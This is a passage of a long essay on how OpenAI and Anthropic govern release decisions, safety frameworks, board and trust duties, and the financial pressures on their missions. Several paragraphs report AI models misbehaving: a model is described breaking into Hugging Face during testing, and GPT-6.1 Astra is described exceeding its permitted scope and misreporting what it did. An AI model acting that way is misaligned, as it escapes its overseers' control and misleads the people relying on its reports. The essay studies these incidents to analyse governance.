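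A narrower condition might suit AI companies better. An executive who kept a serious warning from the board could lose all the share awards she had not yet received. Directors could use messages and test reports to establish that she had withheld the warning, without having to estimate how much safer a model had become. The penalty would apply even if no accident followed, and it would cover conduct that falls short of the bad faith a court would require. The main drawback is that managers might protect themselves by reporting every minor anomaly to the board, so someone independent of management would have to sort the warnings before the directors saw them.

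## Daily operations: safety policies and release decisions

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has the main say over whether to release a model. Each company publishes a safety framework that sets out which risks it tests for and what it must do before training or releasing a model. Under both frameworks, managers make the release decision, and directors and trustees usually review it or hear about it afterwards.

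Both companies accepted commercial costs in 2026 to be cautious. But little public evidence connects those decisions to their unusual legal structures, and Anthropic dropped its most demanding safety promise the same year.

### From test results to launch at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI had trained the drug-design model from the earlier examples, which gave some testers useful advice about a dangerous virus. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff would run automated tests on a variant of the model that rarely refuses requests, to estimate what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. They would send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that could ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outside experts.

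The group then judges whether the model has reached one of two levels of danger, "High" or "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy regulators, describes similar levels for biology. A model reaches the lower level if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and the higher level if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The drug-design model would probably count as High. OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

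Staff would therefore write a second report, on safeguards such as training the model to refuse questions about viruses or offering it only to vetted laboratories. The advisory group can recommend a release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but should try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He also appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group. An adviser who often recommended delays might not get a second term. But OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so overruling a strong warning would leave evidence.

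The board can reverse his decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved the committee's concerns. The attorneys general later secured the power for the committee to halt a release. The chair's testimony about delays suggests that the committee reviews important models before launch. Stokel-Walker adds that committee member Paul Christiano attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer.

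### From test results to launch at Anthropic

At Anthropic the main document is a Risk Report, which covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff use. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether training and release plans can go ahead. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with their decisions and the internal criticism.

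These reports appear every three to six months, so a model may launch between them. If the drug-design model were significantly more capable than any model whose risks Anthropic had already analysed publicly, the company would have to publish a separate analysis at release. The policy does not require the company to show the board that analysis first, though it must brief the trustees regularly on training, tests and safeguards.

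Anthropic also promises to keep its existing protections against its models helping with biological weapons, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The company could therefore sell the drug-design model with its virus advice blocked, and the directors might have no decision to make.

The process changes if Anthropic justifies a risk by pointing to its competitors and that argument plays "a major role" in the decision to proceed. Both the board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report. For example, if people kept getting past the classifiers but a rival was already selling an equally dangerous model, Anthropic might argue that its own launch would add little to the danger.

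This is the closest the trust comes to a direct say over a release. It makes sense here, because a company under commercial pressure will easily persuade itself that someone else would do the damage anyway. But the officer in charge of the policy also interprets it, and could conclude that the comparison with rivals played only a minor role. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, without the trustees' consent.

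OpenAI has a similar rule about competitors but does not require a special vote. It can lower the safeguards it requires if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them. It must announce the change, find that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival.

### Whose duties apply to the decision

The special duties these companies adopted apply to directors and trustees. The people who make release decisions may not be directors or trustees, or may be acting in another role when they make them.

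| Person or body | Part in a release | Duty that applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides | An officer's ordinary duties; the mission-only rule applies to him as a director |
| A delegate who is not a director | May decide instead | Ordinary duties to the company |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can review or halt | Duty to the charity's mission |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Decides with the scaling officer | An officer's ordinary duties; the balancing duty applies to him as a director |
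| Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive | Ordinary duties to the company, unless also a director |
| Anthropic's board | Receives the report; must approve it if the case depends on rivals | Balancing duty |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives the report; must approve it if the case depends on rivals | Duty to the trust's purpose |

The gap is widest at OpenAI, where Sam Altman could delegate the release decision to an executive who isn't a director and whom the mission-only rule doesn't mention. Even if Altman makes the decision himself, he does so as chief executive, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to him in that role. Either board could close the gap by requiring its own recorded vote before the company releases any model above a certain level of danger. The directors would then have to apply their special duty to the release decision.

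Breaking a promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not violate California's SB 53, because both companies wrote separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases, so a prosecutor could argue that breaking those rules also violates SB 53.

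### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made several expensive safety decisions after its models broke into Hugging Face. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and put its largest training run on hold.

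OpenAI also made continuous monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20 percent more computing power. Nobody had been continuously monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Astra went on sale that month as GPT-6 Astra.

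OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. These tested whether the model stayed within its permitted scope and how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

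Public accounts do not establish who made the final decision. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate had the authority to make it. The safety committee may have been involved, since it does most of its work in private, but OpenAI has not credited it with a role. The decision fits the framework, which treats evidence that a model follows instructions and does not deceive people as one way to show that it is safe to deploy.

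Stopping the launch also made commercial sense. Businesses do not want software that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did, and another public failure so soon after the Hugging Face incident could have been very expensive. OpenAI had other new models to sell, including two it had released the week before, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An ordinary company might well have made the same choice, so the episode is weak evidence about the nonprofit's influence, though it is good evidence that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI.

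### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Also in June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed wider sales by about two months.

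Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required this. The dangerous capabilities it covers include help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but it has no separate threshold for hacking. On April 2 the company had clarified that it could pause development or deployment even where the policy did not require it. So the managers used their discretion cautiously.

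The policy gave that discretion to Dario Amodei and the scaling officer. There is no public sign that the directors or trustees pushed for the restriction or had to defend it. Selling first to organisations that protect important software may also have been good business, because a widely reported attack using Claude could have cost Anthropic more than two months of sales.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

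The dispute with the Pentagon probably carried the greatest commercial risk of the three. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on prohibiting its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 26, 2026, Amodei publicly refused to drop these limits, arguing that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with companies that sell to the military. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

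Amodei announced the refusal as chief executive and defended it on moral and technical grounds. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with the scaling policy, and Anthropic sets its limits on customers in a separate usage policy. No public account appears to show that the board voted on the refusal or that the trustees asked for it.

Anthropic's legal form may still have helped it refuse the Pentagon, because it shields directors from investors who object to such a refusal. It is hard to tell how much it helped, because the founders who refused also designed the company's structure, and the same convictions could explain both decisions. A better test would be a case in which directors or trustees stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested come closest, but too little about them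 is public to judge.

Such evidence may exist in minutes that outsiders never see. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

### Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, two days before Amodei's refusal, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy. The summary of the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promised to meet the standard it recommended for the industry if it had to do so alone.

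Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. In a race against a careless rival, the kind of race that many people who worry about AI fear most, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

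Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that newer models had arrived before the studies were finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and a RAND report had described the strongest level of security for models as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

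Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. This may be right, and saying so openly was better than formally keeping the promise while quietly redefining it so that it no longer applied. But the old promise was supposed to withstand competition. Anthropic acknowledges that it expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped governments would help by then. When they did not, it changed the promise before reaching the point where it would have been hardest to keep.

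Changes to the policy need the board's approval, and the board must consult the trust first, so the directors presumably agreed to the rewrite and the trustees presumably heard about it in advance. If any of them objected, they did not prevent it. A duty to balance profit and public benefit would allow the board to approve or reject the rewrite.

### Smaller revisions, in both directions

Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and some of the changes strengthened oversight. In April the trust gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The policy also began to require regular briefings for the trustees, so they depend less on knowing what to ask for.

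Other changes loosened requirements. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that one of its security levels had to withstand, and it activated that level the same month. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that insider theft was not the main danger at that stage. In July 2026 it stopped promising to show completely unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

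In an October 2024 review, Anthropic also admitted to missing some requirements. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, which could have made models look less capable than they were. It judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The three-day delay was minor, but the response shows how easily a company that writes its own rules can solve a compliance problem by relaxing them.

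### OpenAI's changing framework

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk", and would now consider releasing even one with a critical risk if a rival had already released something similar. That allowance is a more substantial concession than the change in method that accounts for part of the difference. OpenAI previously measured the risk left after safeguards, but now measures what a model can do and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

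The same revision removed persuasion from the list of closely tracked dangers and gave less priority to safety drills. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and that continuous testing was more durable than drills. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after admitting that Astra might already have reached that level. By then it considered the framework, most of which dated from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was building.

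A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. This requirement would be a real improvement, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, long before anyone had to approve a release.

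At OpenAI, changes to the Preparedness Framework go from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive, who can therefore amend the rules that are supposed to restrain him. Material changes to the company's separate legal framework do go before its safety committee. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to its safety policy, which is a stronger check than the chief executive's approval, although it did not preserve Anthropic's promise to pause.

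### The missing computing power

OpenAI's clearest broken promise was its July 2023 pledge to give, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with its work told Fortune that month that it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

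OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. That could be sensible, but it does not explain the missing computers. The promise had a number and a deadline, which made it far easier to check than a duty to humanity, but nobody outside the company had a practical way to enforce it. Three years later, OpenAI accepted a 20 percent overhead for monitoring its most capable training runs. This differs from what it had promised the team, but it suggests the company could find the resources once its own models had caused an immediate problem.

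*OpenAI Report Card* counts this team among four safety groups that OpenAI dissolved over about two years. The last was the Preparedness team, dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. Dissolving a team can leave no one clearly responsible for handling a warning, even if the team's work continues.

### Reporting a concern from inside

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously or by name. They can choose which executive receives the report, and at least one of the choices does not work under the scaling officer. A complaint about that officer can go to a director. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a serious safety risk.

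This channel is well designed for reporting breaches, but a dangerous decision can comply with the policy. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it also left employees fewer decisions to report as violations. A researcher who thinks a permitted launch is reckless can use what Anthropic describes as a general forum for safety suggestions, or criticize the launch in feedback on a Risk Report, but that feedback reaches the board and trustees after the decision. The policy does not list the trustees as recipients of staff complaints. Adding them would be an easy improvement, since they have less reason than executives to protect the launch schedule.

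OpenAI also lets any employee raise concerns about its framework and promises to investigate them. The framework does not specify when the company must tell the board about a complaint, though California law now requires regular summaries of staff reports about catastrophic risks.

Employees also need to be able to speak after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former staff from those agreements. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

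A reporting channel helps only when someone recognises that a warning is serious. OpenAI's staff let the Hugging Face test continue, and better whistleblower protection would not have changed that decision. It might have been changed by a rule that certain events automatically stop a test and are reported to the safety committee.

### Staff letters and outside reviewers

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies took their concerns to the American government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Appealing to the government makes sense if they accepted Anthropic's view that one company cannot safely slow down alone. Amodei called for a slowdown that September, and Altman supported the call. The letter may have made this easier for both, though they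 had other reasons, including the summer's security incidents.

Outside reviewers can tell directors things that managers have missed or played down. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything. They can publish their criticisms if they protect confidential details.

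In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

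Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The directors and trustees should have received those examples in the full report, but they may not have had the expertise to draw the same conclusion. The review also gives them a reason to worry about future releases. If the risk is low mainly because today's models are limited, the case for release will weaken with each more capable model unless the safeguards improve as quickly.

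## What growth and fundraising do to a company's mission

AI companies get the money for better safeguards from investors and customers who mostly want growth. Special voting shares can stop investors from taking over a company or outvoting its founders, but they do much less to reduce the company's need for more money. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, it had commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It must pay many of them whether or not its products sell.

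### Amoral drift in numbers

A company can come to prioritize profit even when its shareholders would prefer to give up some of it to avoid harm. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) calls this amoral drift and traces it largely to takeovers.

Suppose a company is worth $100 a share if its managers run it cleanly and $110 if they don't, but the dirty way does $30 of harm to outsiders for every share. If the shareholders give harm to outsiders half the weight they give their own money, they count it as $15 and would vote to give up $10 to avoid it. Under Hart and Zingales's formula, a shareholder votes for the clean option if the weight she puts on harm is greater than the lost profit divided by the harm, which here is $10 divided by $30, or one third.

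Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $105 a share. He will buy any share he is offered, and he announces that if he ends up with more than half, he will force out everyone else at $102. A small shareholder compares her options:

| | She sells | She keeps her shares |
|---|---|---|
| The bid succeeds | $105 a share | $102 a share |
| The bid fails | $105 a share, and she can buy back at $100 | Shares worth $100 |

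A small shareholder does better by selling in both cases. If she owns 100 shares and the bid succeeds, selling earns her $300 more than holding out. She would count her portion of the harm as $1,500 if her sale decided the outcome, but if the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, she counts it as only 15 cents. Other small shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder gets the company, runs it the dirty way and makes at least $5 a share.

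Nobody has a similar financial reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up. A philanthropist who did so would have to pay at least $110 a share for something worth $100 afterwards. Hart and Zingales assume that she would get no lasting satisfaction from preventing the harm. They cite an experiment in which 10 to 25 percent of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might call. It suggests that many people avoid having to give, but a few very rich donors look for chances to give, so the assumption is probably a little too strong.

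The model also describes an older takeover market, as Hart and Zingales acknowledge. Delaware law now makes it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and a bidder facing a poison pill must in effect win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because boards and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

### The sale of Vectura

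Vectura, a British company that developed inhalers for lung disease, looks like a case of amoral drift. In 2021 the private equity firm Carlyle offered 155 pence a share for it, and the tobacco company Philip Morris International offered 165 pence, or about £1 billion in total. Health charities urged shareholders to reject the tobacco company, but Vectura's board recommended the higher offer. By mid-September, Philip Morris had about three quarters of the shares.

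The way Philip Morris bought the company fits the model well. It first planned a deal that needed a 75 percent majority in a shareholder vote, then switched to an offer that each shareholder could accept separately and that needed only a little over half the shares. Anyone who held out risked owning a small part of a company that Philip Morris controlled and could remove from the stock exchange.

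Other facts about the Vectura sale fit less well. Large institutions owned much of the company, and some must have known their decision could matter. Because the vote never took place, nobody knows whether shareholders would have chosen Carlyle's lower offer. It is also unclear how much harm the new owner could do, since it was buying a maker of medical inhalers and said it wanted to move beyond nicotine.

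Philip Morris also lost most of what it paid for Vectura, which it agreed in 2024 to sell for £150 million upfront and up to £148 million later. In the model, the bidder wins because the dirty company is worth more. The case is therefore weak evidence that takeovers reward harmful conduct, though it does show that investors will sell to a buyer many people find objectionable for about 6 percent more than a rival offers.

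### The founder's defences

According to Hart and Zingales, a founder can try to hold a company to its mission by writing the mission into the charter, appointing a like-minded board that chooses its own successors, or keeping shares with extra votes, as the founders of Google and Facebook did. They doubt that courts would enforce a mission statement, because shareholders rarely win suits against directors under the business judgment rule. They also warn that a board nobody can remove may protect incompetent managers.

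*The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic increase in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, sometimes for actions that may lower a company's market value. Hart and Zingales prefer to let shareholders vote on company policy. AI companies have mostly given outside shareholders less power instead. This protects the mission from greedy investors, but it also shuts out investors who want more caution.

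Competition might make shareholders more willing to vote for the clean method. Suppose careless rivals cut prices until the dirty method earns only $4 a share and the clean method can't cover its costs. Choosing clean would then mean closing down, but it would cost shareholders $4 a share instead of $10. Hart and Zingales use a similar example to question the common view that competition drives out good behaviour. This argument offers little help to an AI company that believes it must keep competing to do any good.

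They also consider a company whose only rival will do the damage anyway, and leave open whether that makes it acceptable for the company to do the same. Anthropic had to answer a version of that question in 2026 and decided it could no longer promise to pause alone.

### Dilution and staged financing

A founder can lose control of her company just by raising money. Suppose she owns 60 percent of a startup that raises money five times, each time issuing new shares that make up a fifth of the enlarged company. Each round cuts her stake by a fifth, from 60 percent to 48, 38.4, 30.7, 24.6 and finally 19.7 percent. She loses her majority in the first round, when the company is probably still small. She may not mind much, because if the company is eventually worth $10 billion, her remaining stake is worth about $2 billion.

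Most of this dilution tends to happen early, because a valuable company can raise large sums by selling a small stake. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so the new investors got less than 7 percent. In November it sold roughly 1.4 billion new shares at $83 each, about 8 percent of the company at its $1.5 trillion valuation. But the people who bought those shares gained nothing from the company's earlier growth, and will make money only if it becomes more valuable.

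Staged financing gives investors influence without votes, because they pay in instalments that each depend on a milestone. For example, a startup might have received $25 million, with another $75 million due if it has a million users by June. Its directors can legally postpone the launch to do more safety tests, but if they miss the milestone, the startup may run out of money in August.

OpenAI faced a similar deadline with much more money at stake. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. This put heavy financial pressure on the nonprofit's directors to give up the old structure, though the attorneys general still obtained substantial concessions.

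Anthropic's instalments depend on hardware and other conditions. According to Zinner, the chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and Google had offered another $20 billion on conditions. Paying Anthropic as it installs chips does not directly reward an early release, but a company with more chips needs more customers to pay for them. When Anthropic listed, AMD paid $2.5 billion and Google about $10 billion immediately, so that money no longer depends on conditions.

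### Suppliers and staff who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, argues that AI companies have protected themselves against ordinary investors when staff and suppliers are the greater threat. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary investors but gave large stakes to staff and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups can do far more damage because staff can leave and suppliers can withhold computing power, while an ordinary investor can only sell her shares or complain.

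Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. Anthropic has spread this risk across more suppliers, but many of them are also investors. Of the seven companies that bought $26 billion of its non-voting shares in November, five already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. One of them, Broadcom, supplies equipment to Anthropic, has offered to lend it money to rent that equipment, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock.

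These roles can give a supplier conflicting interests. As a shareholder, it may welcome a risky launch that could double Anthropic's value. As a lender or landlord, it mainly wants Anthropic to stay solvent, which could make it more cautious. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might not mind a long delay to the launch.

The chapter makes a similar argument about staff. An employee paid only a salary wants her employer to survive and gains little if it takes a large risk that succeeds, but shares give her a reason to want the risk. Skilled AI staff also find new jobs easily, so they have less to fear if the risk fails. OpenAI's valuation in its staff share sales rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which made many employees rich on paper before they had much chance to sell.

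How strongly employees' shares affect their behaviour depends on how much money a decision puts at risk. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in Anthropic shares. The six-month delay of the drug-design model in the earlier examples would cost the company a third of 1 percent of its value, and her about $10,000. She could easily accept that for the sake of safety. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors considered valuing the company's shares at zero, and an employee with a similar holding there could have lost the whole $3 million. Staff shares therefore seem to be a small obstacle to an ordinary delay but a very large one to a decision that could break up the company.

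The chapter acknowledges that its explanation of what happened at OpenAI is speculative. Loyalty to Altman and the board's silence also mattered there. Its claim that ordinary shareholders pose little threat to these companies depends on the companies being private. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so its defences against them are more useful than the chapter suggests.

One proposed remedy is a loan called FLY paper, short for "flexible low yield". Lenders who support the company's mission accept low interest, and their loan turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. A company that borrowed $1 billion at 2 percent instead of 6 would save $40 million a year, which it could use to pay staff in cash rather than shares. Existing shareholders would have a reason to defend the mission, because abandoning it would dilute their shares. The main difficulty is finding enough lenders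 who will accept low interest. Someone would also have to decide when a company had abandoned its mission, which is hard if the mission is to benefit humanity.

### What special voting shares can stop

Special voting shares counter pressure investors exert through votes. They hardly affect most of the other pressures, because those are contractual or practical.

| Pressure | Do special voting shares stop it? | What remains |
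|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a bidder | Yes, if the shares control the board | The holders may agree to sell |
| Dilution | They protect votes | The founders' share of profits still shrinks |
| Staged financing | No | Investors can withhold the next instalment |
| Suppliers who own shares | They stop suppliers from electing directors | Suppliers still control prices and capacity |
| Staff who own shares | They limit staff votes | Staff can still leave |
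| Fixed bills | No | The company must find the money |

The people who hold the votes also have to want to protect the mission. A founder who changes her mind can use the same votes to abandon it, and investors who disagree cannot stop her.

### Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic's listing was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion offering in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The final offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to shareholders who sold some of their stock. Including a $26 billion private sale, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses.

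That is about 13 percent of what it has committed to spend. In September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* described the company's plans to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, largely under deals it could not cancel. By November 10, Anthropic was reporting $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations running until 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Some of the increase may come from counting more contracts.

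| Part of the commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030, including that first year | $451.6 billion |
| Minimum owed to Google | $121.3 billion |
| Minimum owed to Amazon | $110.0 billion |
| Minimum owed to Microsoft | $44.9 billion |

Anthropic owes the three minimum amounts even if it does not use the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Other contracts are less firm. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) found that $213.8 billion of the total in an earlier November filing was subject to conditions or termination rights. But these contracts made up only about $4.3 billion of the payments due in the first year. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion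 that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

Some rights to end a contract apply only if the supplier fails to meet its terms. The technology analyst Nick Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a cloud company, because Lambda missed a lease deadline. A right like that would not help Anthropic if its directors wanted to slow down for safety reasons and Lambda had delivered on time.

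Fixed costs make caution more expensive. A hypothetical company has $100 billion in yearly revenue, $55 billion in computing costs and $40 billion in other costs, leaving a profit of $5 billion. Its board delays a model, and revenue falls by a tenth. If computing costs also fell by a tenth, the company would still make $0.5 billion. If it had committed in advance to paying the full $55 billion, it would lose $5 billion.

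Directors can feel this pressure even if no investor votes against them. They may keep their seats but still need someone to cover the loss, and lenders or new investors can ask for faster releases in return. Hart and Zingales note that a founder who wants managers to pursue profit can load the company with debt. Long computing contracts can also push managers toward profit, even if the founder signed them to serve the mission. Guardians may feel the pressure more than most, because they may believe the mission fails if the company goes bankrupt.

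In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. A full year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following year, before staff and other expenses. But revenue had grown 47 percent in a single quarter, so the bills look manageable if growth continues. The danger is a slowdown. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic would still have to pay its computing bills.

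A slowdown would have one advantage for safety. Anthropic could run safety tests at little extra cost on computers it had already paid for and customers weren't using. At present, it has too few computers to meet demand. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. Using a computer for safety tests now means taking it away from paying customers.

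The contracts also outlast the people who are supposed to protect the mission. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and a trustee who joins in 2035 will have to deal with bills the company agreed to in 2026. The trust would probably have more influence over future releases if it could question the largest contracts before the company signed them.

### Public benefit corporations and Etsy

There is little evidence from other companies. In a 2021 study of early-stage investment in Delaware public benefit corporations, the legal scholars Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that conventional venture capital firms were investing significant amounts in them. This is evidence against the fear that investors would refuse to fund such corporations, but the study did not measure how the companies behaved after the investment.

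Selection also makes the result hard to interpret. Founders who expect investors to object may never choose to form a public benefit corporation, and investors who dislike the form can fund other companies. A better study would match each public benefit corporation with a similar ordinary startup, then compare what the two did when pursuing their missions became expensive.

The Associated Press names the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva as listed public benefit corporations. All three still had that status in November 2026, so a stock-market listing does not automatically end it. But their missions fit well with their businesses. Warby Parker gives away glasses as it sells them, and Lemonade donates some leftover premiums to charities its customers choose. Both practices cost money but may also attract customers. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell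 University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". The three companies have barely faced that test, and none has had to consider withdrawing its main product because it might endanger strangers.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, retreated from its mission. It was an ordinary corporation, but the nonprofit B Lab had certified it as a B Corp for good social and environmental conduct. Etsy listed in 2015. Two years later, with its shares well below their first-day price, an activist hedge fund demanded that it cut costs. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff. At the end of 2017, it let the certification lapse rather than become a public benefit corporation, as B Lab required.

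Etsy is a good example of how a company can come under pressure after listing, even without a takeover. The example applies less to OpenAI or Anthropic, because Etsy had no mission guardian, special voting shares or balancing duty. The old management had also let costs grow quickly, so a new chief executive might have cut jobs even at a company that kept its mission. Etsy's shares rose strongly over the next few years, which suggests that at least some of the changes were sound business. But thousands of its sellers went on strike in 2022 when it raised its fees.

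### Google DeepMind and Lévesque's comparison

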